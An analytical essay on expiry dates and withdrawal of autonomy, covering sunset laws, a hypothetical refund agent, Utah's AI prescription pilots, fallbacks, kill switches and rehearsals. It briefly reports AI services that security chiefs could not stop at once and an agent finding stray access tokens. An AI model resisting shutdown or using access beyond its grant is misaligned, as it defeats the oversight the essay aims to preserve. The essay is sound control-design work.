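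| Outcome | Repeated renewals, then repeal in June 2026 while collection continued | Permanent since July 2025 | Lapsed in September 2004 | Lapsed in March 2020 |

The most plausible explanation is that laws survive when a lapse would soon hurt people who know they would be hurt and have no good substitute. Taxpayers would have noticed a higher bill, while the FBI could often get the same records another way. Congress let Section 702 lapse even though it had no adequate substitute, but members who voted against the June extension knew that collection would probably continue for another nine months. If this explanation is right, Congress will probably restore the law in some form before or soon after March 2027, when the harm from doing without it becomes immediate.

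Bundling the renewal of an expiring law with other measures has sometimes helped it pass and sometimes hindered it. Republicans badly wanted to pass their budget bill, so including the tax cuts helped the cuts survive. Few senators needed the gun makers' bill that much, and the digital-currency ban put senators off. Supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it through the defence bill because Congress passes one every year.

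An expiry date can end a useful law as easily as a bad one. All three laws lapsed because their supporters couldn't agree on a final version or disagreed about something else (the middle row of the first table), not because Congress had considered them and decided they had failed. The Senate had voted for the weapons ban six months before it expired, both chambers had voted to renew Section 215, and the House had passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 in April.

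Section 215 and Section 702 survived several deadlines before they lapsed. If a law has a 15% chance of lapsing at each deadline, it has a 56% chance of lapsing by the fifth. That assumes the chance stays the same, but it may fall if people rely on the law more each year, because each deadline would then be harder to enforce than the last.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen defends laws that end on a set date in general terms, and thinks they particularly suit newly recognised risks. Legislators know little about such risks and may overreact. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more, and it puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to keep the law. This resembles the retailer's three-month trial of its refund agent, except that the law is already in force while legislators learn, so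 people may come to depend on it.

The renewals of 2006, 2015 and 2024 give this argument some support, since each added limits after people had seen how the government used its powers. But Congress can amend a permanent law too, and in 2015 Snowden's disclosures and a court ruling against bulk collection may have mattered more than the expiry date. The clearest effect of the deadline was that supporters of the existing law could not simply refuse to negotiate.

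Kysar (2011), a sceptic of temporary laws, denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The tax cuts fit that view, because Congress chose their 2025 expiry date to satisfy a budget rule, not because it expected to learn anything by then. A Texas review is much better designed to inform lawmakers, since staff have to publish their findings before legislators vote.

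Critics also argue that repeated deadlines invite lobbying, because each one gives interest groups something to fight for and politicians another chance to seek their support. Total lobbying may not rise, since an industry that would spend up to $10 million to win a ten-year tax break might spend up to $1 million on each of ten one-year breaks. But a group with permanent lobbyists can turn up every year much more easily than members of the public. When a Texas review recommended deregulating or transferring some health-related licensing programs, the commission received about 2,500 public comments, according to the Texas Comptroller.

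The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favours smaller government, complains that special interests use sunset bills to make government larger. Legislators who want to keep an agency have to pass its bill, so special interests try to add other provisions to it. The foundation wants to remove this "must pass" feature. That would reduce opportunities for lobbying, but if agencies could survive without a bill, the expiry date would lose most of its force.

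Deadlines also produce hurried votes, as they did twice in Congress in April 2026. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a letter from the campaign group and 26 others, objected that adding Section 702 to the defence bill would avoid an open debate on reform. The deadline had given opponents a chance to block renewal, but supporters could still try to time the vote for when few members would want to vote no.

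People may also have to pay to adapt to a temporary law twice, once when it begins and again when it ends. Ginsburg et al., three law professors who see some advantages in temporary laws, list these repeated costs among the drawbacks, along with lower-quality law. A company that expects a permission to end can avoid some of the second cost by keeping its old staff and tools. If it expects renewal, it has little reason to keep them, and by the deadline it may be unable to manage without the permission.

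## Would an expiry date on an AI system's autonomy work?

Suppose the retailer's agent may issue refunds on its own for 24 months, after which staff must approve every refund again unless the directors renew the permission. By the deadline, the old approvers have left and the harm has risen to $130,000 a month. Restoring staff approval would still cost more than it saved, so the directors renew the permission, just as they would have kept the agent if there had been no deadline.

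An expiry date can work better only if it changes what people do before it arrives. If the retailer expected the autonomy to lapse, it might keep some trained approvers and the old software as a fallback.

### When would a company prepare for a lapse?

Say the fallback costs $10,000 a month, or $240,000 over the 24 months, and cuts the cost of a lapse from $1.2 million to $300,000. If *p* is the chance that the permission really will lapse, the fallback is worth its price when

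*p* × $900,000 > $240,000

which means that *p* has to be above about 27%. If the retailer thinks a lapse is less likely than that, it does better to let the approvers go and take the risk. The threshold falls if the fallback has other uses. If it also saved an expected $100,000 by keeping the desk open when the agent's supplier had an outage, a 16% chance of a lapse would be enough.

Once the fallback exists, ending a permission that causes $130,000 of harm a month costs $300,000 and saves $720,000, so the directors let it lapse instead of renewing it. The retailer's expectation therefore tends to come true. If it expects a lapse, it prepares and can then afford one, but if it expects renewal, it reaches the deadline with nobody to approve refunds, so the directors renew.

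After routine renewals, the retailer expects more of them. If it starts with no idea how strict the directors will be, it could estimate the chance of a lapse at the next deadline using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of lapses so far and divides by the number of deadlines so far plus two.

| Renewals so far, with no lapse | Estimated chance of a lapse next time | Keep the fallback? |
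|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 1 | 33% | Yes |
| 2 | 25% | No |
| 3 | 20% | No |

The preparations end after just two renewals. If the directors refused to renew at the third deadline, the estimate would jump to 40%, and it would take three more renewals to bring it below 27% again. But by the third deadline the fallback no longer exists, so the directors would have to spend $1.2 million to be believed next time.

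The retailer should learn less from a renewal if the agent was obviously doing well, since even strict directors would have renewed it. If only one agent in five goes bad and the directors end only the bad permissions, the chance of a lapse is 20% however strict they are. The retailer then has no financial reason to keep a fallback, and if it bears all the harm itself, it is probably right not to. If customers bear some of the harm, whoever grants the permission would do better to require a fallback than to hope the deadline encourages one.

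### A promise the directors will want to break

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the directors' difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, and the government builds the dams. People foresee this, so they build the houses. The plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

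The refund desk's managers are in the same position as the house builders. The directors want the managers to believe that a bad agent will lose its permission, so that they keep some approvers. But the managers know that if they keep none, the directors will find it too expensive to let the agent's permission lapse.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that the rule-maker can't easily change later. The retailer could bind itself this way, for instance by promising a large customer in a contract that people will approve refunds from a set date. But a rule that ends the permission regardless of results is very expensive if the agent is good. At the original harm of $60,000 a month, a forced lapse without a fallback would cost the retailer $1.2 million plus $960,000 in lost gains over two years. A better rule would end the permission only if the harm exceeded a figure the directors had set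 in advance. Someone would have to measure the harm, and the directors would have to keep the rule even when they disliked the result.

### Expiry dates on phones and websites

Google has made expiry work on Android phones. Since 2020, Android has withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, from apps that the owner hasn't opened for a few months. Google extended this to older phones from late 2021. Expiry causes little trouble here because few people depend on an app they don't open. If they open it later, the app asks for the permission again, and they can grant it in a second.

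Some apps do useful work in the background without anyone opening them, such as those that let parents check where a child is, so Google lets these apps ask the owner to switch the reset off. The expiry applies by default to permissions that nobody uses, and people can exempt the ones they rely on. A retailer could easily copy this by cancelling any permission its agents hadn't used for 90 days. That would remove stray tokens like the one an agent found at PocketOS, but it would leave the refund permission in place because the agent uses it every minute.

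Website certificates are a closer match, because people do depend on them. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Once the certificate expires, visitors see a warning or can't connect. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software left customers of the British network O2 without mobile data for about a day.

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen certificate. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that began issuing free certificates in 2015, chose a lifetime of 90 days partly to push site owners to automate renewal. In 2025, browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. A company with 100 sites will then need almost 800 renewals a year, and nobody will consider each one individually. Let's Encrypt stopped emailing expiry reminders in 2025 because most of its users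 had software that handled renewal.

Automated renewal software has to prove each time that the applicant controls the web address, so a former owner can't keep renewing a certificate for long after the address changes hands. But nobody checks whether the site is legitimate, so a fraudulent shop can renew as easily as a bank.

If the refund permission expired every week, the retailer would probably automate the renewal too, or give it to a manager who approved it every time. Claude Code's users approved nearly all the permission requests they saw, and managers might give a weekly renewal form no more attention. A two-year term gives people a reason to review the agent properly, but it also lets a bad agent run for longer before anyone reviews it. The retailer could have software check a few figures every day and people reconsider the whole arrangement once a year.

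### Authority that depends on fresh evidence

Two proposals from 2026 would replace the expiry date with a condition: an agent would keep its authority only while there was good evidence that it should have it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how this might work when people and agents delegate tasks to one another. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent could hold a standing permission while it had, for example, a current safety certificate or a reputation score above some threshold. For high-stakes work such as healthcare, its permission would last only for that task, and a person might have to approve it. If the agent's score dropped suddenly or monitoring software flagged suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel the agent's permissions and any it had passed to other agents.

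The score could draw on a tamper-proof record of past tasks, including whether the agent finished them, kept to its limits and met deadlines. Whoever delegated the task would judge the quality of the result. Other agents could vouch for particular skills, and a further score could reflect how clearly the agent explained its work and whether it followed safety rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

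A successful fraud at the refund desk looks like good work, because the agent paid quickly, stayed within its limit and left the customer happy. Its score would stay high until somebody recognised the fraud, so the retailer would still need a few people who can judge claims for themselves. The managers whose budget the agent improves might also be the people rating it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a scheme that handles stale evidence better. It checks whether evidence is valid and also whether it applies to current conditions. Suppose an agent passed its tests for trading shares on its own in a calm market. In a crash, the test results are still genuine but are little guide to how the agent will perform, so the system cuts its authority, perhaps by allowing only smaller trades, requiring a person's approval or limiting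 the agent to giving advice. The agent can regain authority when new evidence supports it, but never beyond a ceiling set by the person or organisation it acts for.

This fits the refund agent well. The retailer tested it before cheats had learned which claims it would accept, so those tests don't apply to the claims it gets now. But for the system to take this into account, someone must record in advance that the tests depended on honest customers, and find a way to measure whether customers have changed. In Shajari's scheme, the organisation's policy, which can include a regulator's requirements, determines how much authority the evidence justifies, and software applies that policy. Shajari accepts that writing a requirement into the system doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

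Neither proposal has been tested much. Tomašev and colleagues offer a design but no experiment. Shajari ran scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The agent's authority shrank and recovered as planned, and the system rejected orders approved under authority that had since changed. These tests covered only trading and involved no real money.

They also couldn't test how an organisation would respond when the system cut off an agent the organisation relied on. Automatic cuts partly solve Kydland and Prescott's problem, because they don't depend on the directors being willing to act. But the same directors write the policy and could loosen it the same day. Sending decisions back to people also assumes that people are available to make them, and an automatic cut may come without warning on the busiest day of the year.

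### Utah's twelve-month agreements

Utah is trying out expiry dates on permissions for AI. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that relax a state rule for one company's product if the agency that regulates the industry also signs. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement initially lasts at most 12 months. The office may grant up to two 12-month extensions if the company asks, but neither is automatic. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

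The three-year limit is more credible than most deadlines because the office can't grant a third extension. But the AI's role may continue after the limit, since the pilots are meant to help legislators decide whether to change the rule permanently.

The law that created the office also has an expiry date. Legislators first set its repeal for May 2025, then passed an amendment that year postponing it to July 2027.

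Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes, was the first company to get an agreement for prescriptions. The agreement's first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026. But the service had been operating only since January, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy (2026), and in late April a doctor was still approving every renewal. More than half the term had therefore passed without any evidence of how the AI performed alone. Even officials who mean to be strict may be tempted to extend an agreement that expires before they have that evidence.

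Utah fixed part of this in its agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the 12 months start only when the company makes the AI available to customers. The pilot began on 5 October 2026. Vaidya reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) that it was one of three health pilots the state added that autumn despite controversy over the programme. The law authorising these agreements, as amended in 2025, will expire three months before Nolla's agreement does.

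Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and severe cases. Review by doctors loosens in three stages, but published accounts of the stages differ. The table compares *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) with the office's FAQ, which describes the standard for pilots of this type and uses Nolla as its main example.

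| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | The office's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes alone for 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily | Doctors review decisions weekly |
| 3 | A doctor reviews a sample weekly | Doctors review at least 10% of prescriptions monthly |

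The accounts also differ on what moves the pilot forward. A count of 100 or 500 patients measures only how much people have used the AI. Under the FAQ's performance test, a company can apply for weekly review once the AI and the doctors have agreed at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, provided the AI has never continued with a case that its rules required it to stop.

Agreement with doctors is reasonable evidence of an AI's competence if the doctors are paying attention. If they approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users did, an AI could pass the 95% test without being any good. Requiring two doctors helps, but the test would be stronger if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

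### When does review tighten again?

Utah's rules do provide for tighter oversight. According to the FAQ, the company has 24 hours to report a severe injury to a patient, a critical system failure or a data breach. The report pauses the AI's independent prescribing, and doctors go back to reviewing everything. Kydland and Prescott would favour this kind of rule, because officials set the trigger before anyone had a reason to argue about it.

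The FAQ names no such trigger for an AI that slowly gets worse, as the refund agent did. A pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance, but the office doesn't say that it has to go back a stage. Sending it back automatically would be harder than it sounds. Suppose Nolla's AI writes 400 prescriptions a month and doctors check 40 of them. If its true rate of agreement with doctors is 96%, about the rate Nolla reports, the sample will fall below 95% by chance in roughly one month in five. If the true rate has fallen to 90%, the sample will still reach 95% in roughly one month in five. A rule based on a single month would therefore often send back a good AI and sometimes miss a bad one. Checking more prescriptions or combining several months would reduce both errors, but the first would take more of the doctors' time and the second would slow the response.

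The office could also negotiate tighter review, but Nolla's agreement requires all parties, including Nolla, to sign any change to the company's operating plan. The office's real power is the threat to cancel, which is believable now because Nolla has few patients and they can get the same creams from an ordinary doctor.

An expiry date may become less believable if the service grows. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). If 20,000 patients paid that price, each needed one prescription in a given month, and a doctor took five minutes to review each one, Nolla would need about ten full-time doctors. Its whole income would come to about $60 for each hour of their work, so it would probably have to stop taking patients or raise its price. The state could accept that for acne, because a few weeks' delay does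 little damage. It would be much harder to accept for an AI that renewed blood-pressure drugs for a large part of the state.

### How much should lapse, and who should decide?

A permission can lapse in part. The retailer could return only the largest 10% of refunds to people, which would take two of the original 20 approvers. If the reversal cost shrinks in proportion, this costs $120,000 and gives up $10,000 a month in saved wages. Whether it is worth doing depends on where the harm comes from. The table compares the options over 24 months, assuming a total harm of $130,000 a month.

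| What lapses | One-off cost | Saving over 24 months | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without a fallback | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | Loses $480,000 |
| Everything, with a fallback | $300,000 | $720,000 | Gains $420,000 |
| The largest 10% of refunds, if they cause 10% of the harm | $120,000 | $72,000 | Loses $48,000 |
| The largest 10% of refunds, if they cause 60% of the harm | $120,000 | $1,632,000 | Gains $1,512,000 |

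The second row leaves out the $240,000 the retailer has already spent on keeping the fallback. Even so, a partial lapse is easily the best option if the harm is concentrated in a few refunds, and no better than a full one if the harm is spread evenly. A partial lapse also gives the retailer two trained approvers and a record of how well people judge claims, which makes withdrawing more autonomy later cheaper. Cheats would probably respond by making smaller claims, so the retailer would have to keep tracking where its losses came from.

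Under stepwise reduction, a manager who expects to lose only a tenth of the agent's authority has little reason to prepare for losing all of it. Stepwise reduction suits an agent that gets worse gradually, but the retailer would still need a way to stop the agent completely if there were a sudden large fraud.

The person who decides on renewal shouldn't gain from it. The agent saves the refund desk $100,000 a month, so the head of that desk is a poor judge of whether to keep it. An internal auditor would be better, but independence doesn't lower the reversal cost. If the retailer bears all the harm and has no fallback, an honest auditor would also renew. Independence makes more difference when others bear some of the harm. If customers lost another $130,000 a month, an auditor who counted their losses would find that a full lapse saved $3.84 million over two years, and would end the permission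 even if doing so cost $1.2 million.

Utah has already had a dispute over who should judge. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board only advises, and the two offices that had signed the agreement refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was approving every renewal. That was a good answer in April, but the offices could not have given it once the AI was working alone.

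The two offices wrote that the state had no financial interest in any company. But the AI office designed the pilot, and fostering innovation is one of its three official aims, so it has some stake in the result. The board has a stake too, since most of its members belong to the profession whose work the AI would take over. Self-interest could make a panel of doctors too strict with a useful product, just as it would make the product's maker too lenient.

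The office has since slowed Doctronic's path to autonomy. The AI used to qualify for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. The state also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. It is unclear whether the board's letter prompted these changes, but a working group from the board now meets the office regularly to discuss proposals.

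Outside auditors and universities also examine the pilots' records. Auditors who had no patients to lose and were paid the same whatever they found would be less biased than either the office or the board. Utah could let such auditors decide on extensions, but for now the office that signed the agreement decides.

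## What has to be in place before launch for autonomy to be withdrawn later?

Even an impartial auditor may extend a bad permission if nobody is left to take over the work. The retailer can avoid this by paying for a fallback from the day its agent starts issuing refunds alone. A fallback is cheapest to set up then, because the 20 approvers are still in their jobs and no other software depends on instant refunds yet.

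### The refund desk with a fallback

As before, suppose the fallback cuts the reversal cost from $1.2 million to $300,000. It costs $10,000 a month, which lowers the agent's net benefit to $90,000 a month. Under the decision rule, withdrawal pays once the monthly harm exceeds $102,500, which is that benefit plus $12,500 for the reversal cost spread over 24 months.

| | No fallback | With a fallback |
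|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit of the agent | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Reversal cost | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
| The retailer grants autonomy if the harm is below | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| The retailer withdraws autonomy if the harm rises above | $150,000 | $102,500 |

The retailer without a fallback kept its agent when the harm reached $130,000. With a fallback, it would lose $40,000 a month by keeping the agent, so withdrawal would cost $300,000 and save $960,000 over 24 months. That saving includes the $10,000 a month the retailer would no longer spend on the fallback. If it would have stopped paying for the fallback anyway, withdrawal would save $720,000, still well above the $300,000 cost.

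The fallback also removes a reason to delay withdrawing autonomy. In the earlier example, the retailer expected harm of $160,000 a month and did better by waiting to see whether the harm settled at $140,000 or $180,000. With a fallback, it would withdraw in either case, so waiting a month would cost it $70,000 with no benefit.

### Keeping the old process in use

The $10,000 pays the wages of two approvers. If the retailer kept two people on refunds full time and then withdrew the agent's autonomy, those two would face ten times the work they could handle. The retailer could instead have 20 people from other departments each spend half a day a week approving refunds, which takes the same number of hours and keeps all 20 in practice. If it then withdrew the agent's autonomy, the $300,000 would go mainly on covering their other jobs and repairing software.

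Regular practice protects against loss of skill, but the retailer could also lose its procedures and its budget for approvers. A holdout group, a set of customers or teams that never moves to the agent, helps preserve both. The retailer might choose a tenth of its customers at random and have the 20 part-time approvers handle all of those customers' refunds. Somebody then has to keep the training manual up to date, and the finance department can't cut the whole budget.

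A holdout group also limits how much other software comes to depend on the agent. If one refund in ten still takes two days, the accounting program needs a way to record a refund that is awaiting a decision, and the courier can't promise every customer their money back before the van leaves. Programmers have to allow for slow refunds from the start, so there is less to repair if the agent's autonomy is later withdrawn.

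The retailer can also compare the two groups to see how many bad claims its staff and the agent each let through in the same month, from the same sort of customers. Customers have to be assigned at random, because cheats who could choose would pick whichever approver was easier to fool.

The disadvantage is that a tenth of customers wait two days for money that others get at once. For the same reason, the group has to exist before launch, since setting it up a year later would take instant refunds away from people who had got used to them.

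### Registers and narrow permissions

A dependency register lists every program, team and outside company that relies on the agent's permission. Each entry names someone responsible and describes what would go wrong if refunds slowed down. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and other components of an AI system. That would help the retailer replace a model, but to withdraw autonomy, the retailer needs to know what people have built on top of the agent.

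People forget to fill in registers, so the retailer should automate part of the work. If every program and partner needs its own key to receive refund notices, the list of keys shows who is using the data. That list would include the courier, which never appeared on the payment company's access list, but it would miss a team that got the notices from a colleague's spreadsheet.

Narrow permissions keep the register short, because fewer things can depend on a permission that allows little. The retailer could issue one token for late parcels and another for damaged goods, each with its own limit. If cheats learned to fake photographs of broken plates, the retailer could give damaged-goods claims back to staff and let the agent keep handling late parcels. Narrow permissions also limit the harm an agent can do before anyone reacts. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne warns in TechTarget's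 *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that a mistake can do much more damage once an agent has access to data, tools and external systems.

### Triggers and rehearsals

A written trigger specifies in advance what will end the agent's autonomy and who will end it. The retailer might decide that the head of fraud will hand all refund decisions back to staff within a week if estimated losses average more than $102,500 a month for three months. A second trigger could stop the agent at once if it paid out an unusually large amount in a day. A deputy would need to cover for the head of fraud during holidays.

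This protects against managers who keep hoping for a better month. The directors could still rewrite the trigger, but they would have to do so openly and overrule a named person. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends that companies decide in advance what evidence they need before restoring an agent's autonomy. Otherwise the retailer might restore it after one quiet month.

Rehearsals test whether any of this works. On a quiet day, the retailer could revoke the agent's permission and have staff approve every refund until the evening. It would learn how long the queue grew, which programs failed and whether the agent had really stopped. The last check matters because several security chiefs quoted in the Cloud Security Alliance article tested their kill switches and found AI services that they couldn't stop immediately and had to isolate in a series of steps.

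Some evidence suggests that practice helps, though none of it comes from withdrawals of autonomy. Dell's *Cyber Resilience Confidence vs. Capability Gap* reports that 61% of organisations that simulated a cyberattack at least monthly had recovered successfully from real incidents, compared with 38% of those that tested less often. Dell sells recovery products. Organisations that run monthly drills probably also have larger security teams and better equipment, so the drills may account for only part of the gap.

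### Undoing an action and undoing a grant

Some companies now sell tools that reverse what an agent has done. Rubrik's Agent Rewind is supposed to return systems to a clean state after an agent's mistaken or malicious actions, according to a Rubrik-sponsored interview published by SiliconANGLE (2026). Such a tool might cancel a night's worth of wrong refunds, but the agent would still be able to issue refunds on its own.

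Even undoing an agent's actions is difficult, because restoring the agent doesn't reverse the changes it has already made to records and transactions. theCUBE Research, SiliconANGLE's research arm, interviewed 25 security and technology leaders for a study released in October 2026. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports that 19 of them had agents in production and that none of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Eleven of the 25 acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across systems.

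In SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026), only four of the 25 organisations had tested their response to an incident involving AI, and that count includes partial exercises. The study was about recovering from an agent's mistakes, so it is unclear whether any of the four had practised doing the agent's work without it. Some of the others may have thought a test unnecessary because people were still approving the riskiest actions.

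theCUBE Research did the study for a summit whose main programme Dell led, with further sessions from the storage and recovery companies InfoScale and Infinidat. According to SiliconANGLE's *What to expect during the AI Cybersecurity and Resilience Summit* (2026), theCUBE was a paid media partner and sponsors had no editorial control. All three companies have something to gain if customers feel unprepared. Twenty-five interviews are also too few to estimate how common testing is, though it would be surprising if most companies had rehearsed and the study had somehow missed them.

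A second supplier wouldn't help if the directors wanted people to approve refunds again, either. A rival's model, tested and ready, would keep refunds going if the main supplier failed or raised its prices, and it might resist the tricks that cheats had learned to use on the first model.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airlines have decades of experience with people who must be ready to take over from a machine. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Without the autopilot or the display that normally guides them, the pilots mostly kept to their assigned course, speed and height, although only two of them ever practised flying this way.

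The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flying requires. Casner and colleagues had them navigate without the flight computer, using older radio equipment that none of them practised with. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but several lost track of where they were or what came next. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and only one finished without an error.

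Casner and colleagues also introduced faulty instruments and disabled the usual warnings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many had trouble working out what. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. The seven of the 16 pilots who had said they practised puzzling readings at least sometimes in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

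Staff on a refund desk would probably remember how to use the approval screen but get worse at spotting claims that make no sense. Rehearsing with the same dozen invented claims each quarter might not help much. A holdout group provides better practice, because its claims are real and people who cheat keep changing what they submit.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they began relying on automation, so some may always have been weak at navigation. But a larger study supports regular practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected pilots each fly an approach by hand. Recent practice predicted the pilots' manual skill better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. By the same logic, the retailer should rotate 20 people through the refund desk instead of keeping the phone numbers of 20 former approvers.

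*Flying the Needles* concludes that automation erodes pilots' hand-eye skill, while Casner and colleagues found it mostly intact. But they counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, so they could have missed a smaller decline.

Pilots may also fail to notice their own decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. A retailer should therefore test its part-time approvers on claims for which it already knows the right decision, not just ask whether they feel ready.

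How often people need to practise seems to depend on the task. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skill in defibrillation and emergency airway care declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. The studies it covers found different amounts of skill loss, and most tested novices or recent graduates. An annual rehearsal would still be too rare for some tasks.

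In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines to make every pilot fully capable of flying by hand and to identify suitable opportunities to do so on normal flights. In an earlier draft, quoted in Niles's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, the FAA warned that pilots without enough practice might not be ready when they suddenly had to take control.

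The guidance isn't binding, and airlines don't always follow it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* includes complaints that many airlines discourage or even prohibit manual practice on normal flights. Pilots also fear that if they fly by hand, monitoring systems will record small deviations that make them look bad. Refund staff could easily have the same worry. If they are slower than the agent and the retailer ranks them against it, they will want to stop practising, and their managers may agree.

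### What European law requires

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function (Article 28(8)). The strategy must allow for risks such as the supplier's failure or a decline in the quality of the service (myctrl.tools, *Article 28.8*). Firms must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business, and their exit plans must be "sufficiently tested" (Springlex, 2022).

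A bank could meet these requirements by switching from one company's agent to another's, because the alternative solutions it must identify don't have to involve people. This rule wouldn't cover an agent that the bank built and ran entirely by itself, since there would be no supplier to leave.

It's also unclear how demanding the test has to be. The World Bank's *Business continuity and exit strategies*, which gives similar advice to financial firms in general, offers an analysis of likely costs and impacts as an example of testing, which a bank could do in a spreadsheet. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* describes a harder test of whether the function can keep running during the move, and finds that many firms' plans don't show this. Lawyers often finish their part early and leave operations staff with a timetable that can't work.

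Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people for jobs or loans, so that humans can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system safely.

None of this applies yet, because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). According to the law firm VdA, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Even then, a refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

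Neither rule requires a tested way to work without the AI. A lender could comply with Article 14 by installing a stop button and training someone to press it, yet have nobody who could assess a loan application once the AI was stopped. DORA comes closer because it at least addresses what happens to the work. To cover withdrawal, it would also need to require that one of the tested alternatives not rely on an agent acting alone.

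### Is a fallback worth the money?

The fallback costs a quarter of the $40,000 a month that the retailer originally expected to gain from its agent. Suppose the harm either stays at $60,000 a month for three years or jumps to $130,000 a month after the first year. If it stays the same, the retailer has spent $360,000 on a fallback it never used. If it jumps, the fallback leaves the retailer $300,000 better off over the three years. On those figures, the fallback is worth buying only if the chance of a jump is above about 55%.

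If a worse failure raised the harm to $200,000, the retailer would withdraw autonomy with or without a fallback, but having one would leave it $780,000 better off. The fallback would then be worth its cost if the chance of such a failure were at least about 32%. A retailer that thought both this failure and the milder one unlikely, and bore all the harm itself, could reasonably decide to do without a fallback.

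The argument is much stronger when other people share the harm. If the jump to $130,000 also cost customers another $130,000 a month, a retailer without a fallback would keep its agent, and customers would lose $3.12 million over the next two years. This seems to be the best reason for a regulator to require a fallback instead of leaving the decision to companies.

A fallback can also become less effective over time, which would leave the retailer paying for protection it didn't have. The studies of pilots suggest that this is a serious risk for plans that people only read or rehearse in a familiar way. The risk is lower for staff who handle real refunds every week. But there could still be too few of them as the business grows, so the retailer should set the size of the holdout group as a percentage of refunds.

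Rivals without a fallback will have lower costs. If the desk handles 60,000 refunds a month, the difference is about 17 cents a refund, and nine customers in ten would see no change in the service. That is a much smaller disadvantage than making every customer wait for approval. The greater danger is probably inside the company, where a manager looking for savings can cut the fallback and see nothing get worse for years. Rules like DORA help with both problems, since every firm they cover has to pay for a fallback and no manager can quietly drop it.

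Collingridge's doubts about prediction apply to the register, which will certainly have gaps. Holdout groups and rehearsals depend less on prediction. If staff approve a batch every Monday morning, they will find out that the fraud tool mistakes those approvals for an attack, even if nobody predicted it. A one-day rehearsal could still miss a program that runs only at the end of the financial year.

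### When people do the job worse

The hardest objection to answer is that going back to people can itself cause harm. The calculations so far are based on staff making no mistakes. If staff would let through $40,000 of bad refunds a month, withdrawing the agent's autonomy avoids $40,000 less harm, and the threshold rises from $102,500 to $142,500. At $130,000, the retailer should then keep its agent even with a fallback. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check blocked, which shows that people can perform much worse than an automated system.

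The retailer therefore needs to know how well its staff perform before it withdraws the agent's autonomy, and a holdout group would show this. If staff turn out to be much worse than the agent, the retailer could use a different fallback. The agent could keep drafting refunds for people to approve, or a simple program could pay small claims from long-standing customers and hold the rest until engineers had fixed the agent.

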